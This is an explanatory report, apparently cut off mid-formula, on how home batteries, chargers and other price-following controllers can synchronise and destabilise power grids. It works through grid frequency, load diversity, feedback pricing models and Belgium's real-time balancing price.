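# Uncoordinated autonomous agents in the smart grid: how local load management and forecasting create system-wide risk

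## How a power grid stays balanced, and why many small decisions matter

An electricity grid connects generators to customers through wires that store almost no energy, so supply has to equal demand at every moment. For most of the history of electric power, a modest number of large power stations adjusted their output to match demand, while customers switched things on and off as they liked. In a smart grid, batteries, car chargers and heaters share that work, using software to measure, communicate and adjust themselves. *Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources with Nodal Pricing in Distribution Networks* (2025) reports that the American grid is expected to add 217 gigawatts (GW) of such small resources by 2028, a pace similar to the growth of large-scale generation.

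Most of this software serves one owner, by lowering a household's bill or keeping a company's schedule accurate. One home makes no measurable difference to a national grid, but a hundred thousand homes running similar software can, without anyone planning it.

### Balance, frequency and reserves

Alternating current in Europe oscillates 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). Large generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is practically the same everywhere and shows whether supply matches demand. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. The system operator, the body that keeps supply and demand equal, monitors the frequency continuously. Britain's operator, NESO, must keep it within 0.5 Hz of 50 and aims for within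 0.2 Hz in normal conditions, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*

How fast the frequency moves depends on the size of the gap and on the energy in the rotating machines, which engineers call inertia. Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, give the standard relation. Without its damping term it reads:

rate of change of frequency = (nominal frequency × power gap) ÷ (2 × rotational energy)

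Suppose that 200 megawatts (MW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) of new demand appear at once on a 50 Hz grid whose machines hold 200 gigajoules of rotational energy, a figure chosen for illustration. The frequency starts to fall at 0.025 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would leave NESO's 0.2 Hz band in eight seconds. With half the rotational energy, it would take four seconds. Inertia is declining because solar panels and modern wind turbines connect through electronics that contribute little or none.

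The system operator closes the gap with reserves, which are power plants, batteries or loads that it pays to adjust when needed. In Germany, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Balancing services*, the fastest layer of reserves must be fully available within 30 seconds, an automatic layer within five minutes and a manual one within 15 minutes. Britain has had a service since 2020 that responds within half a second. When the Austrian operator APG sizes its automatic reserve, it takes into account the biggest imbalance it expects, which may be the loss of the largest power plant unit. This method suits a grid in which large imbalances come from large machines and small customers' changes in demand roughly cancel out.

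### Ramps and local wires

A grid can have enough total generation and still be unable to change its output quickly enough. Engineers call a sustained rise or fall in power a ramp. California has a steep ramp every sunny afternoon, when solar output falls as evening demand rises. CAISO's *Key Statistics* (2026), from the state's system operator, record a three-hour ramp of 24,567 MW (the sheet prints the unit as megawatt-hours) on 16 March 2026, or about 136 MW a minute. Storage can greatly reduce the ramp. In a CAISO presentation, Rothleder (2026) projected a maximum three-hour ramp in 2040 of about 68,000 MW without batteries and about 24,000 MW with them.

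Small devices can also create ramps. *Cross-Atlantic Research Agenda for Scalable Grid Architectures and Distributed Flexibility* (Almassalkhi, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) considers a fleet of identical loads whose control loop takes one second. By the same reasoning, if one broadcast switches 100,000 chargers of 2 kilowatts (kW) each, demand changes by 200 MW in a second, more than California's record ramp added in an average minute. If a controller instead switches one charger per second, demand changes by 2 kW a second and the job takes nearly 28 hours. The chargers are the same in both cases, so the control arrangement determines how fast demand changes.

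The grid's lines and transformers also limit how much power it can deliver. Power travels over high-voltage transmission lines, then through a lower-voltage distribution network to a transformer that may serve a single street. Each component overheats if it carries too much current, and heavy demand at the end of a line pulls the voltage down. The equipment serving a street can be overloaded even when national supply matches demand, and a battery hundreds of kilometres away can't relieve it.

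In the United States, according to Almassalkhi and colleagues, the firms that operate small devices know each device's state but little about the local network, while utilities observe parts of the network but very little behind the customer's meter. Prices do not necessarily supply the missing information. Britain's system operator, NESO, separates the actions it takes for overall energy balance from those it takes to manage overheating wires, stability or voltage. It excludes the cost of the second group from the imbalance price, at which companies settle departures from their schedules. An agent that follows that price can therefore help the national balance while overloading a wire.

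### What an agent does

In this report, an agent is a program or controller that senses local conditions and acts for one owner without needing approval for each action. It may follow a fixed rule or learn.

Some agents do load management, which means changing when or how much electricity a device uses. *Functional role of synchronization* (Mehta and Meyn, 2025) uses the example of a water heater. Its tank stores heat, so the controller can draw power earlier or later as long as the water stays within its temperature bounds. Load management in response to a price or a request is called demand response. Much of the energy use moves to another hour rather than being eliminated. After a cut ends, a heater draws extra power to catch up, and this rebound matters when many heaters end their cuts at the same time.

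Other agents can affect the grid through their forecasts alone, without switching anything on or off. An electricity supplier's program might use tomorrow's weather forecast to predict that its customers will use 500 megawatt-hours between six and seven in the evening, and buy that amount. If they use 520, someone else has to produce the missing 20. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains that trading can end with purchases equal to sales while the physical grid is out of balance, because the trades were based on forecasts.

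Global coordination means any arrangement that makes agents take account of what the others will do, whether by command, limits, negotiation or prices that respond to total demand. Agents can have plenty of information in common without being coordinated. For example, every car charger in a town may be programmed with the same fixed, cheap night rate, but this doesn't coordinate them because the rate stays the same however many start at once.

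### From autonomy to direct control

Widergren (2019) distinguished four types of coordination: remote switching by the utility, optimisation from a central point, reaction to broadcast prices, and markets in which automated devices take part. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, compared the strengths and weaknesses of a similar range. With full autonomy at one end and limits added, it looks like this:

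| Arrangement | What reaches the agent | What remains the owner's choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Local measurements, a clock, perhaps a fixed tariff | Everything | Nothing prevents identical responses |
| Broadcast price | A price, with no reply expected | Whether and how much to respond | The total response is uncertain |
| Price formed from bids | A price that depends on all the bids | What to bid | Needs communication; large players may abuse market power |
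| Limits | A ceiling on power drawn or exported | Anything below the ceiling | Someone must know the state of the wires |
| Direct control | A command | Little or nothing | Privacy, computing burden, a single point of failure |

Grid operators cannot coordinate independently owned devices by dispatching them directly, so they use prices instead, according to *A game-theoretic, market-based approach to extract flexibility from distributed energy resources* (2024). *Distributed Coordination of Deferrable Loads* (2020) explains that central control raises privacy and scaling problems, while a one-way price leaves the operator unsure how demand will respond. Kok and Widergren (2016), in *A Society of Devices*, favoured having devices submit bids, so that the operator can anticipate the response to the resulting price.

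Some arrangements do not fit neatly into any one row. *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (2026) describes controllers that can exchange compact messages with electrically related neighbours and operate without a central supervisor. Salazar-Peña and colleagues gave simulated agents shared indicators of the grid's condition, such as congestion, and let them learn separately. On a test network of 34 nodes, their best version reached 91.7 per cent of the coordination score of a fully centralised benchmark. This suggests that sharing information about the whole grid can replace much of the central control, though how the method would perform with millions of homes remains unknown.

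### One hundred thousand homes

Grids have long managed with very little coordination of customers because separate users switch devices on and off at unrelated times, which keeps total demand smooth. This effect is called diversity, and a small calculation shows how strong it is and how much a grid loses without it.

If 100,000 homes each have a 2 kW charger that is on for a quarter of the time, their average total demand is 100,000 × 2 kW × 0.25, or 50 MW. The variance of one charger's demand, the average squared distance from its mean, is 2² × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 kW². If the chargers switch independently, their variances add, so the variance of the total is 75,000 kW². The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 274 kW, or 0.27 MW. Total demand therefore stays between roughly 49.5 and 50.5 MW about 95 per cent of the time, and a system operator would hardly notice the variation.

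If all the chargers instead follow one signal, each home still charges for a quarter of the time, and the average is still 50 MW. But the total is now either 0 or 200 MW, and its standard deviation is about 87 MW, which is 100,000 times that of a single charger (0.866 kW).

The spread is 316 times larger with a common signal than with independent switching, a factor equal to the square root of the number of homes, 100,000. When homes switch independently, chargers that are on usually coincide with others that are off, so most deviations cancel and the spread grows only with the square root of the number of homes. A common signal makes every home deviate in the same direction, so the spread grows in proportion to the number of homes.

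Real populations fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a weak correlation greatly increases the variation. If the correlation between any two chargers is just 0.01, too weak to notice by comparing two houses, the standard deviation is about 8.7 MW, or about 32 times what it would be if the chargers were independent.

### How diversity disappears

Synchronisation is the loss of diversity when many devices switch at the same time. A shared clock is enough to cause it. Hartmann and colleagues found a pattern with a period of exactly one minute in the frequency of nine grids across several continents. On a research campus in Jülich, Germany, they traced it to battery-based backup supplies, and the manufacturer of one confirmed that its batteries run a self-test every minute. In the Nordic grid the pattern regularly exceeds 0.01 Hz, which is small but enough to activate reserves. The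 researchers infer from this one campus that such devices cause the pattern worldwide, but they do not exclude other sources, and a smart baking oven showed similar peaks. Data from Mallorca support the inference, because the island's grid had no such pattern in late 2019 but had one in 2025, after large batteries were installed. As a simple remedy, the researchers propose starting the tests at different times.

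Trading timetables can also make power stations change output together. Demand changes gradually, but generators that sell in hourly blocks change output in steps on the hour. ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019) attributes recurrent frequency swings to this mismatch. On 1 October 2025, Europe's day-ahead market moved to quarter-hour blocks. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the following three months with the same months of 2024. Time spent more than 0.075 Hz from the target frequency fell from 5.7 hours to 2.3. The hourly swings shrank, as one would expect when smaller steps replace a large common one, but the quarter-hourly swings grew. Frequency quality varies a lot from year to year, so one season is weak evidence for the exact size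 of the gain.

After a common command makes many devices switch on and off together, they may not quickly return to switching at different times. *Power of Ensemble Diversity and Randomization for Energy Aggregation* (Métivier, Luchnikov and Chertkov, 2018) models this recovery in thermostat-driven devices, with simulations of 100,000 of them. Identical devices with no randomness stayed synchronised indefinitely. Small differences in cycle length spread out their switching times again, as did random switching delays, though delays longer than an optimum slowed recovery.

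Herding is synchronisation that arises because agents make the same choice from the same information. Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, simulated it with appliances that behave like fridges and postpone their cooling whenever the voltage drops below a threshold. The appliances all postponed at once, which made the voltage shoot up, and when they all resumed at once it fell further than in the original disturbance. A combined response larger than the need that prompted it is called an overshoot. The overshoots continued after the original fault had cleared, even though every appliance had the same aim, a stable grid. The circuit was far too simple to show how large such swings would be in practice, but it isolates the mechanism.

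In the simulation, random delays stopped the fridges from synchronising without a central controller. Mehta and Meyn, however, think each load needs some global information, both to follow the operator's target reliably and to keep the risk of synchronisation low. Much of the dispute between local autonomy and central oversight is about how much information loads need and who should provide it.

Whether separate, sensible decisions help or harm the grid also depends on how many agents make them. In a hypothetical example from Nardelli and Kühnlenz, if 1 per cent of appliances avoid the expensive evening hours, the peak falls and fewer reserve plants have to run. If 10 per cent do the same, they may create a new peak as soon as the price drops, even though each owner still has good reason to follow the rule.

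## Home batteries that all react to the same price

A home battery with a smart controller can buy electricity when it is cheap and run the house from storage when it is expensive. *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) simulated many homes that do this with the same rule and the same price. Every household gained, but together the homes produced higher peaks in demand than they ever had without batteries. The simulation's main simplification is that the homes' purchases don't affect the price, and later work shows that the size of the peaks depends heavily on this assumption.

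### The rule in one home

The controller keeps track of how much energy the battery holds, its state of charge. Leaving out losses, the equation is:

stored energy after a step = stored energy before it + (power from the grid − power used in the home) × length of the step

At each step the controller compares the current price with an acceptable price, the highest at which it will buy electricity at that moment. If the current price is lower, the home runs on grid power and also charges its battery. If the price is higher, the battery supplies the home while its charge lasts.

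The acceptable price falls as the battery fills. In the simulation it is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for an empty battery and 20 cents for a full one. A straight line between those two points gives:

acceptable price = 40 − 20 × (stored energy ÷ capacity)

A half-full battery on that line buys at any price below 30 cents. This makes sense for the owner, because a home with an empty battery has to pay whatever the next hours cost, so even a fairly high price may be worth accepting, while a home with a full battery can wait for a lower one. The rule needs no forecast and no contact with the neighbours.

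Suppose a household charges its battery with 3 kWh one night at 22 cents per kWh, then uses that energy the next evening, when the price is 35 cents. It saves 3 × 13, or 39 cents, before losses and the cost of the battery. In the simulation, the homes' demand does not affect the price, so the household saves the same amount whether or not the others follow the same rule, and it has no financial reason to care what they do.

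### From a bell curve to a bathtub

Without batteries, the total load in the simulation followed a narrow bell curve around its average, much as the square-root rule for independent homes would suggest. With batteries, the load was most often near the top or bottom of its range and seldom in the middle. When the price was above what most controllers would accept, the homes ran on their batteries and took little from the grid, and when it fell below that level, they bought power at the same time.

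In the simulation, a battery charges at up to 2 kW and a home uses 0.5 kW on average. If all the batteries charge at once, the load per home is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 kW, five times the average.

For 100,000 such homes, average consumption is 50 MW and the ceiling is 250 MW. Again leaving out losses, batteries move consumption to other hours without adding to it, so the homes can be at the ceiling for at most a fifth of the time.

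Han and colleagues found that the total load exceeded twice its average only when homes had batteries with a combined capacity above a threshold. Very small batteries can't do this because they fill up too quickly. In a rough calculation where the homes themselves use 0.5 kW each, keeping the load above 1 kW per home for a whole hour requires more than 0.5 kWh of free space in the average battery.

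Real batteries have produced a similar peak. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 19 studies of home batteries and local grids, one of which is a field experiment by Lopez Garcia and colleagues. They studied 708 installations in low-income British households on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Average grid imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the homes' evening peak before installation.

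### Why the worst peak can follow an expensive spell

In a simulation by Han and colleagues, the worst peaks could come at a moderate price after a long period of high prices, rather than at the lowest price, because the batteries' response depends on how full they are as well as on the price.

In a group of homes with 10 kWh batteries and the straight-line rule above, a long stretch at 45 cents leaves every battery empty, so every controller will pay up to 40 cents. The price then drops to 36 cents, which is still high. Each battery charges until it is 20 per cent full, when its acceptable price has also fallen to 36 cents. That takes 2 kWh, or an hour at 2 kW, so the load averages 2.5 kW per home for that hour.

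Suppose instead that the price has been 24 cents for a long time. The batteries have already charged to 80 per cent, the level at which the acceptable price is 24 cents. When the price falls to 22 cents, they charge to 90 per cent and stop. That takes 1 kWh, and the load averages only 1.5 kW over the hour. The load is therefore much higher in the 36-cent hour than in the 22-cent hour, despite the much higher price.

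A period of high prices also makes the homes more alike. Batteries that began at different levels all run down towards empty, so the prices at which they will charge converge. Nardelli and Kühnlenz found the same effect in simulated washing machines that wait for a low price. While electricity was expensive, the prices at which the machines would switch on gradually converged, and the first lower price switched them all on. To predict these peaks in demand, a system operator would need to know how long the flexible devices had been waiting as well as how the price was about to change.

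### What changes when the price responds

A price that does not change with demand is realistic for tariffs with fixed cheap hours, such as the British one. On the wholesale market, however, extra demand in a cheap hour raises that hour's price. Hirth's *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) follows earlier work by Flath and Gottwalt in calling a price open-loop if it stays as posted whatever load it triggers, and closed-loop if it changes with the load. Han and colleagues used an open-loop price, as did all 18 simulations of home batteries that Hirth reviewed.

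Hirth simulated a neighbourhood of 100 German homes, up to half of which had an 8 kWh battery that could charge at 4 kW. Each battery followed the cheapest possible schedule, calculated with perfect knowledge of the coming prices. In one version, the batteries faced the actual prices of 2025, which did not respond to their charging. In the other, each hour's price rose steeply with the load left for conventional power plants, and that load included battery charging in 190,000 identical neighbourhoods.

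When half the homes had a battery, fixed prices raised the neighbourhood's import peak (the average of the highest 1 per cent of hours) by 83 per cent compared with no batteries. When prices responded, the same batteries reduced the peak by 6 per cent, and the number of hours a year in which they all charged or discharged together at full power fell from 169 to 7. Nationally, fixed prices created new peaks in load, while responsive prices made the load flatter than it had been without batteries.

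Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, derives the difference with a short calculation. If the price is fixed, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour, so the new peak is

other load in that hour + number of batteries × charging power

In the simulated neighbourhood, 50 batteries charging at 4 kW each add 200 kW of load. On the critical December night, the other load was 68 kW in the hour of lowest national demand, so full charging in that hour would bring the total to 268 kW. The old peak, on a February evening, was 169 kW.

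If the price responds, each owner gains by moving to a cheaper hour until no cheaper hour is left. The price is then the same throughout the charging period. Since the price depends on the national load, the load must be level too, so the batteries fill the night-time dip in demand as water fills a ditch. Suppose that the dip is V-shaped, with demand falling and then rising by r gigawatts per hour. When the batteries have filled it to a depth of D gigawatts, the filled part is a triangle of height D and width 2D ÷ r. Its area, D² ÷ r, is the total energy charged, E. Therefore:

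D = √(r × E)

With r at 3.9 GW per hour and E at 76 GWh, D is about 17 GW. One neighbourhood's share is a 190,000th of that, or 91 kW, which brings its total load to 159 kW. This is below the old peak of 169 kW and close to the 163 kW in the full simulation. The formula doesn't include the batteries' charging power or the exact shape of the price curve. Doubling the charging power would add 200 kW to the peak under fixed prices but nothing under responding prices.

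The result depends on the batteries being spread evenly across the country. If only half as many neighbourhoods have them, still with 50 batteries in each, E halves but each neighbourhood's share of it doubles. Local charging rises by a factor of √2, to about 128 kW, and the total of 196 kW exceeds the old peak. If only one neighbourhood has batteries, the national price hardly moves and the result is the same as with a fixed price. An affluent suburb that buys batteries much faster than the rest of the country could therefore overload its transformer even though the national market works well. In all of Hirth's variants with responding prices, the import peak never rose by more than 25 per cent, which most local transformers could absorb.

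A household on a dynamic tariff typically learns its hourly prices the day before, and they don't change afterwards, so the feedback has to come through the companies that buy the electricity. A retailer that ignores its customers' batteries buys too little for the cheap hours and pays the imbalance price for the shortfall, so it has an incentive to predict their response and include it in its bids. Hirth assumes that retailers predict it correctly. That may be reasonable for a fleet whose behaviour is well known, but it is a stronger assumption when the fleet is growing quickly or its software is changing.

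### When the price follows old demand

If the price reflects what the batteries did last time, feedback can make the swings larger. A model of two lines is enough to show this. Both quantities are deviations from their normal level:

demand deviation now = −b × price deviation now

price deviation next = a × demand deviation now

Here b is the number of megawatts by which demand falls when the price rises by one cent, and a is the number of cents by which one extra megawatt raises the next price. Putting the first line into the second gives:

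price deviation next = −(a × b) × price deviation now

The minus sign makes the price alternate between too high and too low. Whether the swings die out depends on the product of the two slopes. Suppose that each extra megawatt raises the next price by 0.02 cents. If demand changes by 40 MW per cent, the product is 0.8. If it changes by 60 MW per cent, because there are half as many batteries again, the product is 1.2. Starting from a price one cent too high, the deviations are:

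| Step | Product 0.8 (cents) | Product 1.2 (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.20 |
| 2 | +0.64 | +1.44 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +0.41 | +2.07 |
| 10 | +0.11 | +6.19 |

Each overshoot is smaller than the last if the product is below 1 and larger if it is above 1. In a real grid, the swings would stop growing once the whole fleet was either charging at full power or not charging at all, and the load would then keep jumping between those two levels.

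Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, proved a general version of this condition. In their basic model, the system operator expects demand in the next period to equal demand in the last one, sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level, and passes it on to consumers, who then adjust their demand. Price elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. The market settles if the elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of supply stays below a limit less than 1 at every price. Near the balance point, this ratio equals the product of the two slopes above.

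The condition guarantees stability, but a market can be stable without meeting it. In one example from Roozbehani and colleagues, the usual elasticity ratio is 2 and the market still settles, because part of the demand doesn't react to the price. They prove this with a more general measure of elasticity.

A stable market may still be volatile. The upper bound on how strongly random disturbances affect the market is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − ratio). It is five times the basic disturbance when the ratio is 0.8 and twenty times when it is 0.95. Batteries raise the ratio because a household that can store electricity loses very little comfort by reacting to a small price change.

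Roozbehani and colleagues found that real-time pricing does little harm when only a small share of customers see the price, because everyone else's demand dampens the loop. They also simulated a market with an average demand of 4 GW and a new price every five minutes. In one run, demand that follows the price replaced most of the fixed demand, and volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another, which kept 70 per cent of the fixed demand and used different cost curves, it was 2.3 times as high.

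Forecasting demand from a weighted average of several past periods helped only a little. Once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, no such forecast could bring the simulated market back to balance from every starting point, although this method could still correct small deviations at ratios up to about 3.

These results are consistent with Hirth's because the prices are based on different information. Hirth's prices already account for the batteries' correct response, while those of Roozbehani and colleagues reflect only consumers' past behavior. A real day-ahead market, where traders try to predict demand, is closer to Hirth's case. A balancing price such as Belgium's, which follows the state of the grid within minutes, is closer to the case Roozbehani and colleagues describe.

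### What varied batteries and rules would change

All the controllers in the simulation by Han and colleagues follow one rule, but real ones would differ. Suppose that the acceptable price for an empty battery is spread evenly between 30 and 50 cents instead of 40 for everyone. After an expensive spell, a drop to 36 cents makes 70 per cent of the homes start charging instead of all of them. If the price falls slowly from 50 to 30 cents, the homes start gradually, but if it drops from 55 to 28 in one step, they all still start at once. Varied rules therefore reduce the response to small price changes much more than the response to large ones.

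Whether a market settles can also depend on how much the batteries differ. Hirth describes a case in which a large fleet of identical batteries has made several night hours equally expensive. Owners then have no preference among those hours, and if one becomes slightly cheaper, every battery may move to it. Retailers who expect the move may bid up the price of that hour, which sends the whole fleet to another. In the two-line model this corresponds to an unlimited b, so the product cannot stay below 1, however small a is. Batteries that differ in capacity, losses or wear have different break-even points, and a small price difference moves only some of them. Hirth's simulation calculated the settled state directly, so it does not show whether a real market would reach it.

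In the same simulation, different household habits made the batteries behave less alike, but only when prices responded. With fixed prices, the average correlation between the hourly behaviour of two batteries was 0.88. With responding prices it was 0.54, which is still far from independence. Smaller price differences made trading with the grid less profitable, so more batteries stored their own home's solar power instead.

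*Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) provides a harder test of variety. It simulates a million consumers, each with a maximum price they will pay. A consumer buys one unit when the market price is at or below that maximum. The maximum then drops to a random lower value, because the need has been met. In each period without a purchase, it has a one in a thousand chance of jumping to a random higher value as the need grows. The consumers never communicate, and their maximum prices differ widely at any moment.

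The consumers still synchronised their purchases, and peaks in demand exceeded 100 times the average of 979 units. In one run, they made 16 per cent of all purchases in the 0.14 per cent of the time when the price was very low. They paid 0.65 on average, below the average market price of 1. The result was similar for several kinds of price series, including one made from the Dow Jones share index.

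The consumers' random changes are independent, but they all receive the same price at once. Those who haven't bought for a while accumulate until the price falls low enough for them to buy. Like the batteries, consumers respond less to a low price if there was another shortly before.

The factor of 100 should not be carried over to home batteries. In the model by Krause and colleagues, a consumer buys about once in a thousand periods, so demand can peak at up to a thousand times the average, compared with five times in the battery simulation. Their model also leaves out all demand that can't wait. As in the battery simulation, their price is fixed in advance, so they show that varied rules alone don't prevent synchronisation when the price doesn't respond to demand.

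Changing the rule's inputs may do more than changing its settings. Nardelli and Kühnlenz added a local voltage check to price-following washing machines, so that a machine starts only if the price is low and the voltage is adequate. With the same prices and starting conditions, the voltage drops became much smaller. Each machine still decides alone, but the voltage, unlike the market price, reflects how much power its neighbours are drawing at that moment.

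### Cooperation and the risk of spikes

Making decisions jointly instead of separately may not prevent extreme peaks in demand. In *Efficiency-Risk Tradeoffs in Electricity Markets with Dynamic Demand Response*, a theoretical study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Huang, Roozbehani and Dahleh found that cooperation makes demand smoother on average but extreme spikes more frequent.

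In the case with an exact solution, each period can bring jobs that must run immediately and jobs that can be split between that period and the next. The price rises in proportion to total demand, and every agent knows how much work is waiting. In one version of the market, each agent minimises its own expected cost, while in the other, the agents schedule their jobs together to minimise the total cost. They might do this by handing control to an aggregator, a company that operates many devices as one.

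When jobs that can't wait need one more unit of power than usual, a self-interested agent with a flexible job postpones 0.25 to 0.29 units of its own work, depending on how often flexible jobs arrive. A cooperating agent postpones 0.5 to 1 unit. Cooperation therefore absorbs ordinary variation better, and it was more efficient at every arrival rate. But the 95th percentile of demand (the level exceeded 5 per cent of the time) was lowest when agents acted selfishly, and it rose fastest under cooperation as flexible jobs became more common.

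The spikes come from postponed work. As long as new flexible jobs keep arriving, some of their work can be postponed to make room for work left over from the previous period. When no new job arrives, nothing more can wait and all the overdue work runs at once. The batteries in the simulation by Han and colleagues behave in much the same way after a long period of high prices, when they have used up their stored energy and buy at the first acceptable price. Such events are rare, so they hardly affect average efficiency, but the wires and reserves have to be able to handle them.

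The model is abstract, and its agents represent utilities and aggregators rather than single homes. It assumes full knowledge of everyone's waiting work, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a very strong assumption. The exact solution covers only jobs that can wait for one period. For longer deadlines, the researchers use approximations, in which relaxing the deadlines reduced both ordinary variation and the build-up of postponed work.

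They also consider a price that depends on both current demand and the amount of waiting work, which lets the operator choose a different balance between efficiency and risk. For home batteries, the price would also depend on how empty they are. Whoever set it would need to know the batteries' state of charge, which can't be determined from the wholesale price or an ordinary electricity meter.

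## Batteries that follow Belgium's real-time balancing price

Belgium's system operator, Elia, publishes a balancing price every minute and encourages companies to react to it. A battery that discharges when this price is high earns money and usually helps the grid. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens as more batteries do this. Balancing was cheapest with about 200 MW of added batteries. From about 450 MW, balancing cost more than it did without the added batteries, but their owners still made a profit. The extra cost comes from overshoots, which happen because the price reflects the batteries' response only after a delay, as in the two-line model.

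### Schedules, prices and reserves

Every connection to the Belgian grid belongs to the portfolio of a balance responsible party, a company that pays for any gap between its portfolio's schedule and what the portfolio actually did. These companies act without direct coordination by Elia, as Claeys explained in *Welke waarde heeft flexibiliteit vanuit het standpunt van de hoogspanningsnetbeheerder?* (2026), an Elia presentation on the value of flexibility. Elia influences them through the information it publishes. Each quarter-hour goes as follows:

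1. Companies trade in advance so that their expected production, purchases, consumption and sales match.
2. During the quarter-hour, Elia tracks the system imbalance, which is the sum of all the companies' gaps, and activates reserves to cover it.
3. Every minute, Elia calculates a provisional price from the reserves it has activated since the quarter-hour began. Companies see it about two minutes late.
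4. At the end, Elia calculates one final price and applies it to each company's average gap over the 15 minutes.

Suppose a battery owner has scheduled the battery to sit idle but instead discharges it at 20 MW for the whole quarter-hour, delivering 5 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the grid is short of power and the final price is €300 per MWh, Elia pays the owner €1,500. At the same price, a company whose customers used 5 MWh more than it had scheduled pays Elia €1,500. If the grid has a surplus, the price is low or negative, and the battery owner can gain by charging. Deliberately departing from a schedule to gain from the price is called implicit or passive balancing.

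Reserves work differently because their owners agree in advance to follow Elia's instructions. According to Claeys, a battery in the automatic reserve receives a new signal every four seconds and must be able to reach its full response within five minutes. The manual reserve has 12.5 minutes to reach full power and runs for a whole quarter-hour. Elia knows how much reserve it has activated and can reduce that amount, but it can only estimate how many batteries will react to a price.

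Belgium accepted this uncertainty because its earlier rules had worked badly. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026), a report for the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk, describes how Elia used to apply different prices to companies with a surplus and companies with a shortage, so helping the grid earned little. In extreme situations, companies that had been helping often went back to their own schedules, which made the situation worse.

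In 2012 Elia introduced a single price for both groups. Greenhouse owners with small combined heat and power plants soon began to adjust the plants' output to the price and provided up to 200 MW of support, although nobody had planned this. Elia later changed its contracts so that larger companies could join in without worrying about liability. Elia accepts this support only from companies with physical plants, and it can ask them to return to their schedules.

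By 2024, Belgium's wind and solar capacity had grown to about four and a half times its 2012 level, while the volume of reserves that Elia contracted had stayed stable. Tolstrup and colleagues attribute this stability partly to implicit balancing. Forecasts and short-term trading also improved over those years, so the trend alone can't show how much implicit balancing contributed.

### How helpful batteries overshoot

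Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and 300 MW of batteries react to the high price. They all discharge, which turns the shortage into a surplus of 200 MW. When the low price reaches them, they all charge, and the grid is then 400 MW short. If the grid spends equal time in these two states, the average is (200 − 400) ÷ 2, or 100 MW short. The average would be the same if the batteries did nothing, so a settlement based on it doesn't reflect the swings that Elia still has to deal with.

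The actual price changes less abruptly, because Elia calculates it from everything that has happened since the quarter-hour began. A slightly more realistic rule is that the batteries discharge when the average so far is more than 25 MW short, charge when it is more than 25 MW in surplus, and otherwise do nothing. Because of the delay, they act in minute 3 on the average for minute 1, in minute 4 on the average for minutes 1 and 2, and so on. With the same shortage and the same 300 MW of batteries, the quarter-hour looks like this:

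| Minutes | Batteries | State of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Idle | 100 MW short |
| 3–4 | Discharging | 200 MW surplus |
| 5 | Idle | 100 MW short |
| 6 | Charging | 400 MW short |
| 7 | Idle | 100 MW short |
| 8–9 | Discharging | 200 MW surplus |
| 10–14 | Idle | 100 MW short |
| 15 | Discharging | 200 MW surplus |

The batteries cut the average shortage over the quarter-hour from 100 MW to 20 MW, but they raised the root mean square of the one-minute imbalances, a measure of their typical size, from 100 MW to 173 MW. They react less often later in the period, because one more minute hardly changes an average that already covers ten. The average resets at the next quarter-hour, and the swings can begin again.

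Elia's reserves can't follow such swings closely. The automatic reserve may need five minutes to respond fully, and here the grid switches between surplus and shortage every two to five minutes. Until the reserve catches up, power flows in from neighbouring countries or out to them.

The owners also receive much less than the provisional price that led them to discharge. That price indicated a shortage, but the final average is within 25 MW of balance, a range in which Belgium's formula gives a neutral price.

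### The simulation by Bruninx and colleagues

Bruninx and colleagues built this loop into a model of the Belgian market and ran it on data from 2023. For each minute, the model takes the imbalance that Elia recorded and adds the batteries' response. It then finds the cheapest combination of reserves to cover the result, using reserve owners' actual bids, and turns to the manual reserve only when the automatic reserve is fully in use. The batteries receive the resulting price after a delay and use it to set their power for a later minute.

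Each battery has an upper and a lower price threshold. It discharges at full power when the price is above the upper threshold, charges at full power when the price is below the lower one, and does nothing in between. It can store enough energy for two hours at full power, and the model limits how often it may cycle. It reacts only to the latest published price, without accounting for its own effect on that price or the reactions of others.

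The researchers chose the thresholds separately for three groups of owners, using prices from 2022. They looked for the thresholds with the lowest value of

w × loss in bad cases − (1 − w) × expected profit

where "loss in bad cases" is the average result in the worst 5 per cent of cases and both quantities are rescaled to be comparable. The weight w is 0 for risk-neutral owners, who care only about expected profit, 0.5 for a medium group and 0.8 for risk-averse owners. In the main simulation, the medium group has 60 per cent of the battery capacity and the other two have 20 per cent each.

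The model also compares three ways of calculating the price. Under the current formula, an imbalance of up to 25 MW in either direction gives a neutral price, halfway between the cheapest offers to raise and to lower supply. In a larger shortage, the price is the higher of the automatic reserve's average price and the price of the most expensive manual reserve in use. In a larger surplus, it is the lower of the corresponding prices. When the imbalance exceeds 150 MW, a supplement can make the price more extreme.

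The second formula removes the jump at 25 MW by blending the neutral price with the reserve price. The weight of the neutral price is

weight = e^(−(imbalance ÷ 25)⁴)

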